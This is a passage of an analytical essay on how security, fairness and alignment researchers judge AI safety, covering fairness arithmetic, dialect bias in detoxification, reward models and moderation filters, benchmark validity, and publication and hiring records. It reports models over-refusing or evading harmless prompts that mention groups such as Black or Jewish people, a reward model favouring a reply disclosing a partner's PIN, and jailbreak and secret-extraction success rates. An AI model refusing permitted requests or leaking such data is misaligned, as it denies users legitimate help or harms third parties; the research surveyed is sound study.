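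The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations.

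## Success: what counts as having made a model safer

After a developer changes a model to fix a reported flaw, someone has to judge whether the change made the model safer. A security researcher would try to break the new version. If informed attackers try hard and fail, the defence has succeeded only for the time being, because their failure cannot prove that it will hold against later attacks. One working attack can show that the defence has failed, and whoever finds it can publish it as a result in its own right.

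Fairness researchers count several kinds of result as success. The gap between groups' error rates may shrink, as it did at the three companies named in *Gender Shades*. A company may drop a product, as Amazon did with its CV-ranking program, or decide not to build one. People may also gain a right to appeal. Silva and Oduro list "contestability and recourse" alongside audits as a subject of ethics research. An appeals process does not change the model's error rate, but it lets someone undo a mistake, so tests of the model alone would miss the improvement.

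Having several criteria means that they can conflict, and for some of them the conflict is a matter of arithmetic.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a company's filter removes prohibited messages, and the company wants it to treat two groups of users equally. Four quantities describe how the filter works for each group:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of the group's messages that really are prohibited.
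- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that really are prohibited.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of prohibited messages that the filter misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate or false-alarm rate, is the share of permitted messages that the filter flags by mistake.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that any three of these fix the fourth:

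FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of prohibited messages for each permitted one, the second is the number of false alarms for each correct catch, and the third is the share of prohibited messages that the filter catches. Their product is the number of false alarms for each permitted message.

Now let the filter have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups. Half of group A's messages are prohibited, and a fifth of group B's. If each group sends 1,000 messages, the counts are:

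| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited messages | 500 | 200 |
| Prohibited messages caught | 400 | 160 |
| Permitted messages | 500 | 800 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable for both groups, and the filter misses the same share of prohibited messages in each. Yet a permitted message from group A is four times as likely to be flagged. The company could raise group B's false-alarm rate to group A's 0.20, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct. Or it could lower group A's rate to group B's 0.05 while keeping group A's flags 80% reliable, but then the filter would miss 80% of group A's prohibited messages.

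So when prevalence differs and the filter makes mistakes, the company cannot equalise PPV and both error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a closely related result for numerical scores. Chouldechova used the formula to explain the dispute over ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates in risk-scoring software. The software's maker, Northpointe, had replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both were right, because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended, so the error rates had to differ if the label was equally reliable for both groups.

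Selbst and colleagues warned that a formula does not determine which quantity to equalise, and Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The formula also does not show that the differences between groups have to be large. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) found that many models can satisfy several fairness criteria together if people accept small differences between groups.

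It also doesn't show that group A's members behave worse. People labelled the messages used to calculate p. If they mislabelled some of group A's harmless messages as prohibited, p is too high for that group, and some of the filter's false alarms count as correct detections.

By the same arithmetic, a security improvement can widen the gap between the two groups' false-alarm rates. Suppose the company responds to people evading the filter by making it catch every prohibited message, and 80% of its flags in each group are still correct. The false-alarm rates rise to 0.25 for group A and about 0.06 for group B. A smaller share of a stricter filter's flags will usually be correct, which pushes both rates up further.

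### Detoxification and African American English

Around 2020, researchers were trying to "detoxify" language models, which meant getting them to produce fewer insults and slurs without writing worse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2. The first trained the model further on non-toxic text. The next two steered the model as it wrote, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second, smaller language model. The fourth had GPT-2 write ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic.

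The researchers first measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. They used non-toxic tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets. As they strengthened one method, that ratio grew to almost 400. Steering with the classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets, and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

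They then took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models continue them. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, so they succeeded by their own measure. But they also made the continuations less fluent and more likely to stray from the topic, more so when the prompt was in African American English.

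Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities by name, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as a sign of toxicity. The labelling problem from the filter example also occurs in this real dataset.

The ratio of 400 comes from a very strong setting on a model that is now old and small. The crowdworkers' judgements are better evidence of what a user would notice, though they cover only 100 prompts. The methods were trained on online comments rather than tweets, which probably explains some of the loss in quality, but not why the loss was greater for one dialect.

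A similar bias may affect the scoring models that guide training from human feedback. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on prompts that each came with a better and a worse answer. When software rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, which a security researcher would call a hole in the guardrail, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The scoring model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the dialect version it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

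The software's sentences are not always natural. In a separate test, all 17 scoring models gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the software's version of the same text. But when Mire and colleagues repeated the test with pairs that people had written, nine of the 17 significantly preferred African American English. They had to run those pairs without a prompt, which is not how developers use scoring models, so we can't tell from either test how large the bias is in practice.

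Silva and Oduro observe that researchers framed and published studies like these as ethics, although the harm came from measures meant to make models safer.

### Filters and refusals in newer systems

Platforms are now replacing older toxicity scorers with language models that apply a written policy. In principle, a model that takes context into account should cope better with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on four general-purpose models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective API, an older scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The test used 300 social media posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community.

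Agreement with the community's labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than posts.

When Chance and Chang changed the policy given to another system, ShieldGemma, to say that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its score for identifying them rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards hateful uses, so it was not much better at telling the two apart. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are more informative about filters that platforms may still be running than about what the newest models could do.

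Strictness alone does not explain these failures. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. On a set of messages that express hatred without slurs, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 messages about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. The services generally flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed coded insults. A filter that reacts to particular words can make both kinds of error, and one that read context better could reduce both.

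A low false-alarm rate can mislead for the same reason. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. One model with a low false-alarm rate did not flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

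Chatbots' refusals give more mixed evidence about dialect. In the FAccT paper *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to complete 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely not to answer when the user began by saying he was a Black man than when he said he was white. Few of these failures looked like the effect of guardrails, since only 38 of the 1,743 non-answers across all versions of the request were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

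Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the request was instead in African American English with no statement of identity, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no such statement. Haq and Saldías call the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest that leaving out the statement made most of the difference, whichever of the two dialects the request was in. The second model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3, never refused.

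*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found little sign of a dialect penalty in refusals. Given paired prompts in standard and African American English, Llama 3.1 refused 11% of each, and two other models almost never refused. The bias the paper reports was in what the models wrote about speakers of the dialect, so equal refusal rates did not make the models fair in other ways.

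Two papers from 2026 add to the evidence that guardrails react to the names of groups. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that Llama 3.1 refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person", while Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language. Gemini's result suggests that a developer can avoid this kind of refusal, at least on neutral prompts. A fair comparison would also have to test whether Gemini still refuses dangerous prompts.

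### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers often support a claim of progress with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, and that it can be hard to judge whether the tests are valid, that is, whether they measure what their makers intend.

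In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

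MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of "alignment" with human preferences, correlated with ability at 78.7% and 62.1%. The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the alignment tests looked much like more tests of ability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher alignment score and advertise the result as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

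Because of this correlation, the score cannot show whether safety work made the difference, though more capable models may well be safer in that they make fewer accidental mistakes. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also reward answers that people prefer, which is closer to usefulness than to either tradition's idea of safety. Greater ability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 in one respect, because it could help design weapons that GPT-2 could not help with.

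In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later found a different problem. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks that supposedly shared a subject often agreed only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be bad, or their makers may have meant different things by the same word. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a smaller check in which 12 models' results on four agent-safety benchmarks also showed little agreement.

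Fairness benchmarks share these weaknesses. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias score, is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that its rankings of models were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

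According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four common fairness benchmarks and found no clear statement of what they measured. If a benchmark's makers do not say which harm a "biased" answer does, nobody can tell from a better score whether the model now demeans fewer people or treats them more equally. The error gaps in *Gender Shades* are easier to interpret because each error is a misclassified face.

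Many papers also leave out basic statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 papers that introduced or studied language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a small improvement is due to chance.

### Methodological pitfalls in security papers

A working attack avoids some of these difficulties because others can try it. But they need access to the same model, and security papers often don't identify it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls.

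Most of the papers (73.6%) did not give enough detail to identify the exact model. A paper might name only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", for example, although OpenAI had offered several versions under that name. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 1,000 attacks against two of these versions. The attacks extracted a secret 4.63% of the time from the first version and 16.11% of the time from the second. A researcher who tested a defence on the first version and compared it with an undefended copy of the second would see a large improvement even if the defence did nothing.

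Other common pitfalls were testing a model on examples that may have been in its training data, and assuming that findings about one model apply to others. In an experiment on finding software vulnerabilities, adding a fifth of the test examples to the training data raised a model's score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A pitfall does not make a paper's conclusion wrong, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid when a company keeps its training data secret. About half of the papers used language models as tools for tasks such as finding bugs, so the figures also cover research that was not about making the models themselves safer. Even so, researchers in a field that tests defences against well-informed attackers should at least be able to identify the model they attacked.

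In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful tweets, a problem that fairness researchers also study. The method's inventors had said that they used GPT-4, but not which version. With one version the method caught 82% of the hateful tweets, and with another it caught 41%. The second version wrongly flagged fewer tweets, since 96% of those it flagged were hateful, against 87% for the first. A platform that switched from the first version to the second would remove far fewer hateful tweets and fewer legitimate ones, even if it kept the same policy.

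## What publication records show

If security, fairness and alignment researchers form separate communities, their publications should show that they write mostly with people from their own community and rarely discuss the other communities' ideas. Three studies have looked for these patterns in thousands of papers, but all three compare only two fields, which they call "safety" and "ethics". Ethics includes the fairness tradition and research on subjects such as privacy and law. Security has no category of its own, so the studies count security papers as safety, as ethics or not at all.

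### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that 12 venues published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the others are FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "safety" or "ethics" if all its terms came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

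The researchers then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of all links are within a field, compared with 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a link between the fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total. If there were 100 such links, there would be about 277 links within safety (73.5% of 377) and about 214 within ethics (68.2% of 314). Links within a field would then make up 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%.

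This arithmetic works only if every author counted belongs to one field or the other, but 51% of authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore almost certainly left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one field. Either choice probably makes the fields look more separate than they are, because mixed authors are the most likely to connect them.

The 51% is not a good measure of contact either. A single term from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, and some terms on the two lists mean nearly the same thing. For example, the safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency".

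Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate pairs of authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table shows what share of pairs are connected within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

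To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the field labels among the authors many times without changing the network. On average, 21.5% of cross-field pairs were then within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% with the real labels. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would make them.

However, two ethics researchers are even less likely than a cross-field pair to be within five steps of each other. If ethics researchers tend to have fewer co-authors, they will be far from everybody, including each other, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

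Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, but most of this concentration comes from the network itself, in which a few people with many co-authors connect almost everyone. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and they still lie on 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled. The division between the fields therefore accounts for only about five percentage points.

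### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can learn from a field without co-writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked instead at the contents of 3,555 papers. Their ethics collection consists of everything the AIES and FAccT conferences published from 2018 to July 2025. Safety research has no conference devoted entirely to it, so they built the safety collection from an earlier dataset and the work of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. It includes preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

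A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" means how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" means how far it brings both fields' concerns together. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
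| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Of the papers that the model could read in full, 95.4% counted as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but low scores can't show that anyone refused. The figure mostly shows that researchers write about their own subject. An ethics paper about human feedback, a method from alignment research, still gets the lowest engagement score if it doesn't discuss safety researchers' views. The safety collection also includes general machine-learning papers, such as one on self-supervised learning at scale, where there was little reason to mention fairness research.

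Few papers argued openly about the other field's approach, but ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject it outright (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers more often bridged the two (2.14% against 1.19%). They were also more likely to mention the other field (about 40% against 25%), but usually only in passing.

Sorting papers by venue creates another problem. AIES had sessions on value alignment from its first meeting, but all its papers count as ethics here. One of them is about designing rewards so that artificial agents behave less greedily, a topic that would have fit easily in Amodei and colleagues' "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Such a paper already shows contact between the communities, but it counts as bridging them only if it discusses their relationship.

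The most interesting result for the security tradition is that none of the 59 bridging papers falls into the category "robustness and adversarial resilience", compared with 20.19% of the disengaged papers. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the 59 would. The bridging papers are mostly about values and governance, and they seem to leave out the technical work of resisting attacks.

The category is broader than its name suggests, though, because its most common topic is how well a model handles data unlike its training data, which need not involve an attacker. The ethics categories also include one for robustness, which covers resistance to jailbreaks, so a bridging paper about attacks could have been counted there instead. The count of zero is good evidence that bridging papers rarely do technical robustness research, but it doesn't prove that none of them discusses attackers.

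Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by hand on 272 papers. At first, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were.

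### The growth of safety research

Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general. The other three were FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a conference on fair access to algorithms and their benefits. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. Another model then reread the ethics and safety papers and kept 4,226 with ethics as a main goal and 2,182 with safety as a main goal.

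Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7%, and safety overtook ethics in 2025 by 69 papers. Safety rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's public release.

Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, based on the one in leading AI companies' frontier safety frameworks. It covers misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. They classify attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore be counted as a safety researcher only for the later work, even if the methods were the same.

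Some of the growth probably came about this way. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work, and 18% were on subjects such as attacks, defences and limits on what models can do. By 2025 those subjects made up 60%. Silva and Oduro did not record the authors' earlier work, so the figures don't show how many came from security.

Very few of the 2,182 safety papers cover the catastrophic risks that first motivated the alignment community. Only 28 are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Laboratories often publish such work as preprints and reports, which Silva and Oduro left out, so the low count does not mean that researchers ignore these subjects.

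### What counts as evidence

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence in each paper. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems in actual use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
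| Attacks on a model | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 2.2% | 37.6% |

The differences fit the habits each community's conferences reward. Ethics researchers are about ten times as likely as safety researchers to study people or carry out an audit, while safety researchers are about six times as likely to attack a model. But most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, and fewer than one in 20 contains an audit, so the famous *Gender Shades* audit isn't typical of what this study counts as ethics research.

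"Ethics" in these figures is a much more technical field than the fairness tradition alone, partly because 65.8% of the ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. At two of these, NeurIPS and ICML, nearly half of the ethics papers are about privacy. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES cover a wider range of topics, including governance, participation and accountability.

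### Race in safety papers

Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a dataset attribute. None of the eight makes race central or names Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, 254 papers deal with race substantially, but only three describe the racial harm in safety terms.

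The authors point out that their definitions produce part of this result. They classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, so they call the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". They therefore rely instead on how often safety papers mention race, what words abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appeared.

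How often safety papers mention race still depends on the definitions, because the sorting rules had already moved most papers about bias out of safety. The words in the abstracts are better evidence because the model recorded them separately from each paper's field. A second model agreed with 96% of those judgements.

The clearest result is where the 254 papers were published. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published 139 of them, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Language-processing conferences published another 85, and the four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30. Someone who follows only the machine-learning conferences will therefore see very little research on racial harm, whatever the right definition of safety is.

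The counts also exclude papers that discuss race only in the main text, and the model missed some abstracts that refer to Black people indirectly, for instance as "dark-skinned patients". Only 1.8% of ethics papers (77 papers) name Black communities, compared with none of the safety papers.

### Where the security papers went

None of the three studies systematically covers the four leading security conferences: IEEE Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS. Roytburg and Miller included the newer conference SaTML and kept 112 of its 130 papers. Silva and Oduro included no security conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not search the security conferences, but they may have picked up some of those papers through a laboratory or an individual researcher.

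Security research does appear at other conferences, and the studies sort it in different ways:

| Subject of the paper | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a language model | Safety | Depends on where it appeared | Safety |
| Fooling an image classifier | Usually safety | Depends on where it appeared | Reliability |
| Protecting private training data | Ethics | Depends on where it appeared | Ethics |
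| Extracting training data from a language model | Depends on the wording | Depends on where it appeared | Safety |

Silva and Oduro classify an attack that extracts private data from a language model as safety, but a training method that protects private data as ethics. Security researchers see both as part of the same problem. Roytburg and Miller also told their language model to put privacy under ethics and robustness under safety, and to exclude papers about protecting a system from "traditional cybersecurity threats". A security researcher who writes one paper on prompt injection and another on data privacy can therefore be counted as a mixed author without working with a fairness researcher.

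The opposite error is just as likely. When a security researcher and an alignment researcher write a paper about jailbreaks together, Roytburg and Miller count it as a link within safety. The paper then adds to the evidence that researchers keep to their own field, even though the two researchers come from different communities.

The disagreement over safety is large even without the security conferences. Among the 4,317 papers that both teams classified, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. Silva and Oduro classified most of the other "safety" papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly, including robustness and uncertainty. The fields' relative size also depends on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller count almost equal numbers of purely safety and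 purely ethics papers (2,874 and 2,959), while Silva and Oduro count nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same years.

### Language models at the security conferences

Evertz and colleagues come closest to counting what the three studies leave out. They searched everything that the four leading security conferences and four software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024, and selected 72 papers whose main contribution depended on a language model. About 38 of these studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the others used models as tools.

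Even if all 38 came from the security conferences, they would be few compared with the 740 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at their ten conferences in the same two years. The standards for inclusion differ, so the comparison is rough. Adding the security conferences would probably not have changed the totals much at that time, but it would have changed which people were in the data.

The number has probably risen since. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer-science conferences. It found 3,854 papers related to language models in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. It gives no separate figure for security, but its method could produce one with fairly little effort.

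Security researchers also publish outside their own conferences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy from leading security venues. Of the 1,162 papers about attacks or defences, 629 had appeared at AI venues and 279 at security venues. The rest were preprints or had appeared elsewhere. A study that leaves out security conferences therefore misses about a quarter of these papers. More than half appeared at AI venues, where studies like Roytburg and Miller's can find some of them and label them as another field's work.

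In the sample, security venues published 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences, a ratio of 2.1 to 1, while AI venues published 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. All four leading security conferences published more papers on attacks than on defences, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, papers on defences slightly outnumbered those on attacks.

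Zhang explains this partly by the difference in what attack and defence papers have to prove. An attack has to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model, while a defence has to hold against many attackers without making the model much less useful. Companies may also keep their best defences secret, so the published record could understate how much defensive work exists.

The ratios depend heavily on which reviews existed. A review of one type of attack cited over 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews organised around a method of protection cited more defences. Attack papers also heavily outnumbered defence papers at computer vision conferences, so the imbalance is not unique to security. Zhang counts tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a system, but many fairness researchers would call them protection.

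### What a three-way study would need

A study of all three communities would have to cover where each one publishes. For security, it would need at least the four leading conferences and SaTML, and for fairness, FAccT and AIES. For alignment, it would need preprints, laboratory reports and probably posts on web forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their data may not capture. It would also need the general machine-learning conferences, which all three communities use.

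The study would also have to separate a paper's subject from its authors' training. Nicholas Carlini, one of the security researchers who got ChatGPT to print its training data, has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both are among the 35 laboratories that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to find safety papers, so the study could classify him as a safety researcher because of his employer, whatever his background. It would be better to label researchers by where they trained and published before their first paper on language models. New researchers have no such record, so the study would need a separate category for them.

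With three labels, researchers could measure contact between three pairs of communities instead of one. Suppose a two-way study finds 60 links within "safety". Security and alignment researchers might have written all 60 papers together, or each group might have written 30 without the other. The two-way study would give the same result whether the groups had merged or only shared a name. A three-way study would also need to compare its results with those from shuffled labels, accounting for how many co-authors each person has. Otherwise, a group whose members usually write alone could look isolated from one community in particular.

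Definitions will remain disputed, so the researchers should publish their results under several of them. People from all three communities should label a sample of the papers without seeing a model's answers first. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because people cite papers for many reasons, including to disagree with them. But ideas can spread between people who never write together, so a study of influence has to look for those ideas in the papers themselves.

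Researchers could use publication records to track how specific practices spread, such as whether a paper proposing a guardrail tests it with an adaptive attack or reports its false alarms separately for different groups of users. If adaptive attacks became more common in papers with no security-trained author, that would suggest the practice had spread beyond the security researchers who introduced it.

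## What hiring records show

Researchers at companies that train language models can test a model before its release and ask for changes, while outsiders usually have to wait for the product. It would therefore help to know how many members of these companies' safety teams came from security, fairness research and alignment. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and the existing counts measure other things.

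Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) offers only a "rough estimate" that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff by organisation, but a reader pointed out that it includes Google DeepMind and leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The analysis lists 25 full-time staff at the research centre where this reader works. The reader guessed that perhaps a quarter of them study how to govern very powerful AI, while the others work on broader subjects, including ethics. By that guess, the centre has about six safety researchers or 25, depending on what "safety" means. CSET searched US job postings from 2010 to early 2026 for AI development jobs, which it defines by their technical work, regardless of the applicants' fields.

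Without a census, the evidence consists of individual careers, a few team closures and job advertisements.

### Two groups of authors

One way to avoid cherry-picking careers is to start from the author lists of two papers discussed earlier. Qi and colleagues argued in May 2024 that a broken guardrail is a security failure, and Weidinger and colleagues published their taxonomy of language-model risks at FAccT in 2022.

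The security paper had 25 authors, 11 of them at Princeton. Most of the others were at other universities, and a few were at companies such as IBM and Sony. The first four authors were all doctoral students. Xiangyu Qi, the first, is now at OpenAI, working to make language models robust, according to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Huang, the second, was a research scientist at Google by 2025. The Sanghani Center at Virginia Tech lists the third, Yi Zeng, as a former student but gives no employer. Debenedetti, the fourth, works for a start-up called AI Sequrity Company while finishing a doctorate, and recently wrote a paper with Nicholas Carlini and others on defending against prompt injection.

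The taxonomy's 23 authors all listed DeepMind as their employer in 2022, and three also listed a university. At least four have since worked elsewhere. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of engagement between safety and ethics papers, went to Carnegie Mellon University. Abeba Birhane founded a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin. Geoffrey Irving joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and Amelia Glaese joined OpenAI.

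| | Security paper, 2024 | Taxonomy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 25 | 23 |
| Most common workplace at publication | Princeton (11) | DeepMind (23) |
| Later workplace established | 3 | 4 |
| Of these, now at a company | 3 | 1 |
| Later workplace not established | 22 | 19 |

This table supports only limited conclusions. The known cases in the first group are the students at the top of the author list, who were about to look for jobs anyway. Those in the second group are people whose moves attracted attention, so anyone who quietly stayed at DeepMind is among the missing 19. The groups also had different options, because people at Princeton could move into a company, while those at DeepMind already worked at one and could only stay, change companies or leave. Kasirzadeh and Birhane had also listed a university affiliation in 2022, so their later jobs don't suggest that anyone pushed them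 out.

Each list also includes more than one kind of researcher. Irving was already known for alignment research, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the security paper, also co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. The safest conclusion is that a doctorate in attacking machine-learning systems can lead directly to a job at a large developer, and that at least one developer employed many people to write about discrimination and other social harms.

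### Three departures from Google

In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He believed that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default and that papers should read like science rather than press releases or legal briefs. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, that getting a paper approved had become much harder, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He kept the details of his complaints private, and his account does not include DeepMind's side.

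Carlini had three options: a year at Anthropic, a new security nonprofit with potential funders, or a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before anyone used them. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a company job was easier to quit. Anthropic's staff had told him that they treated safety as research to publish rather than as a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received assurances another applicant might not get.

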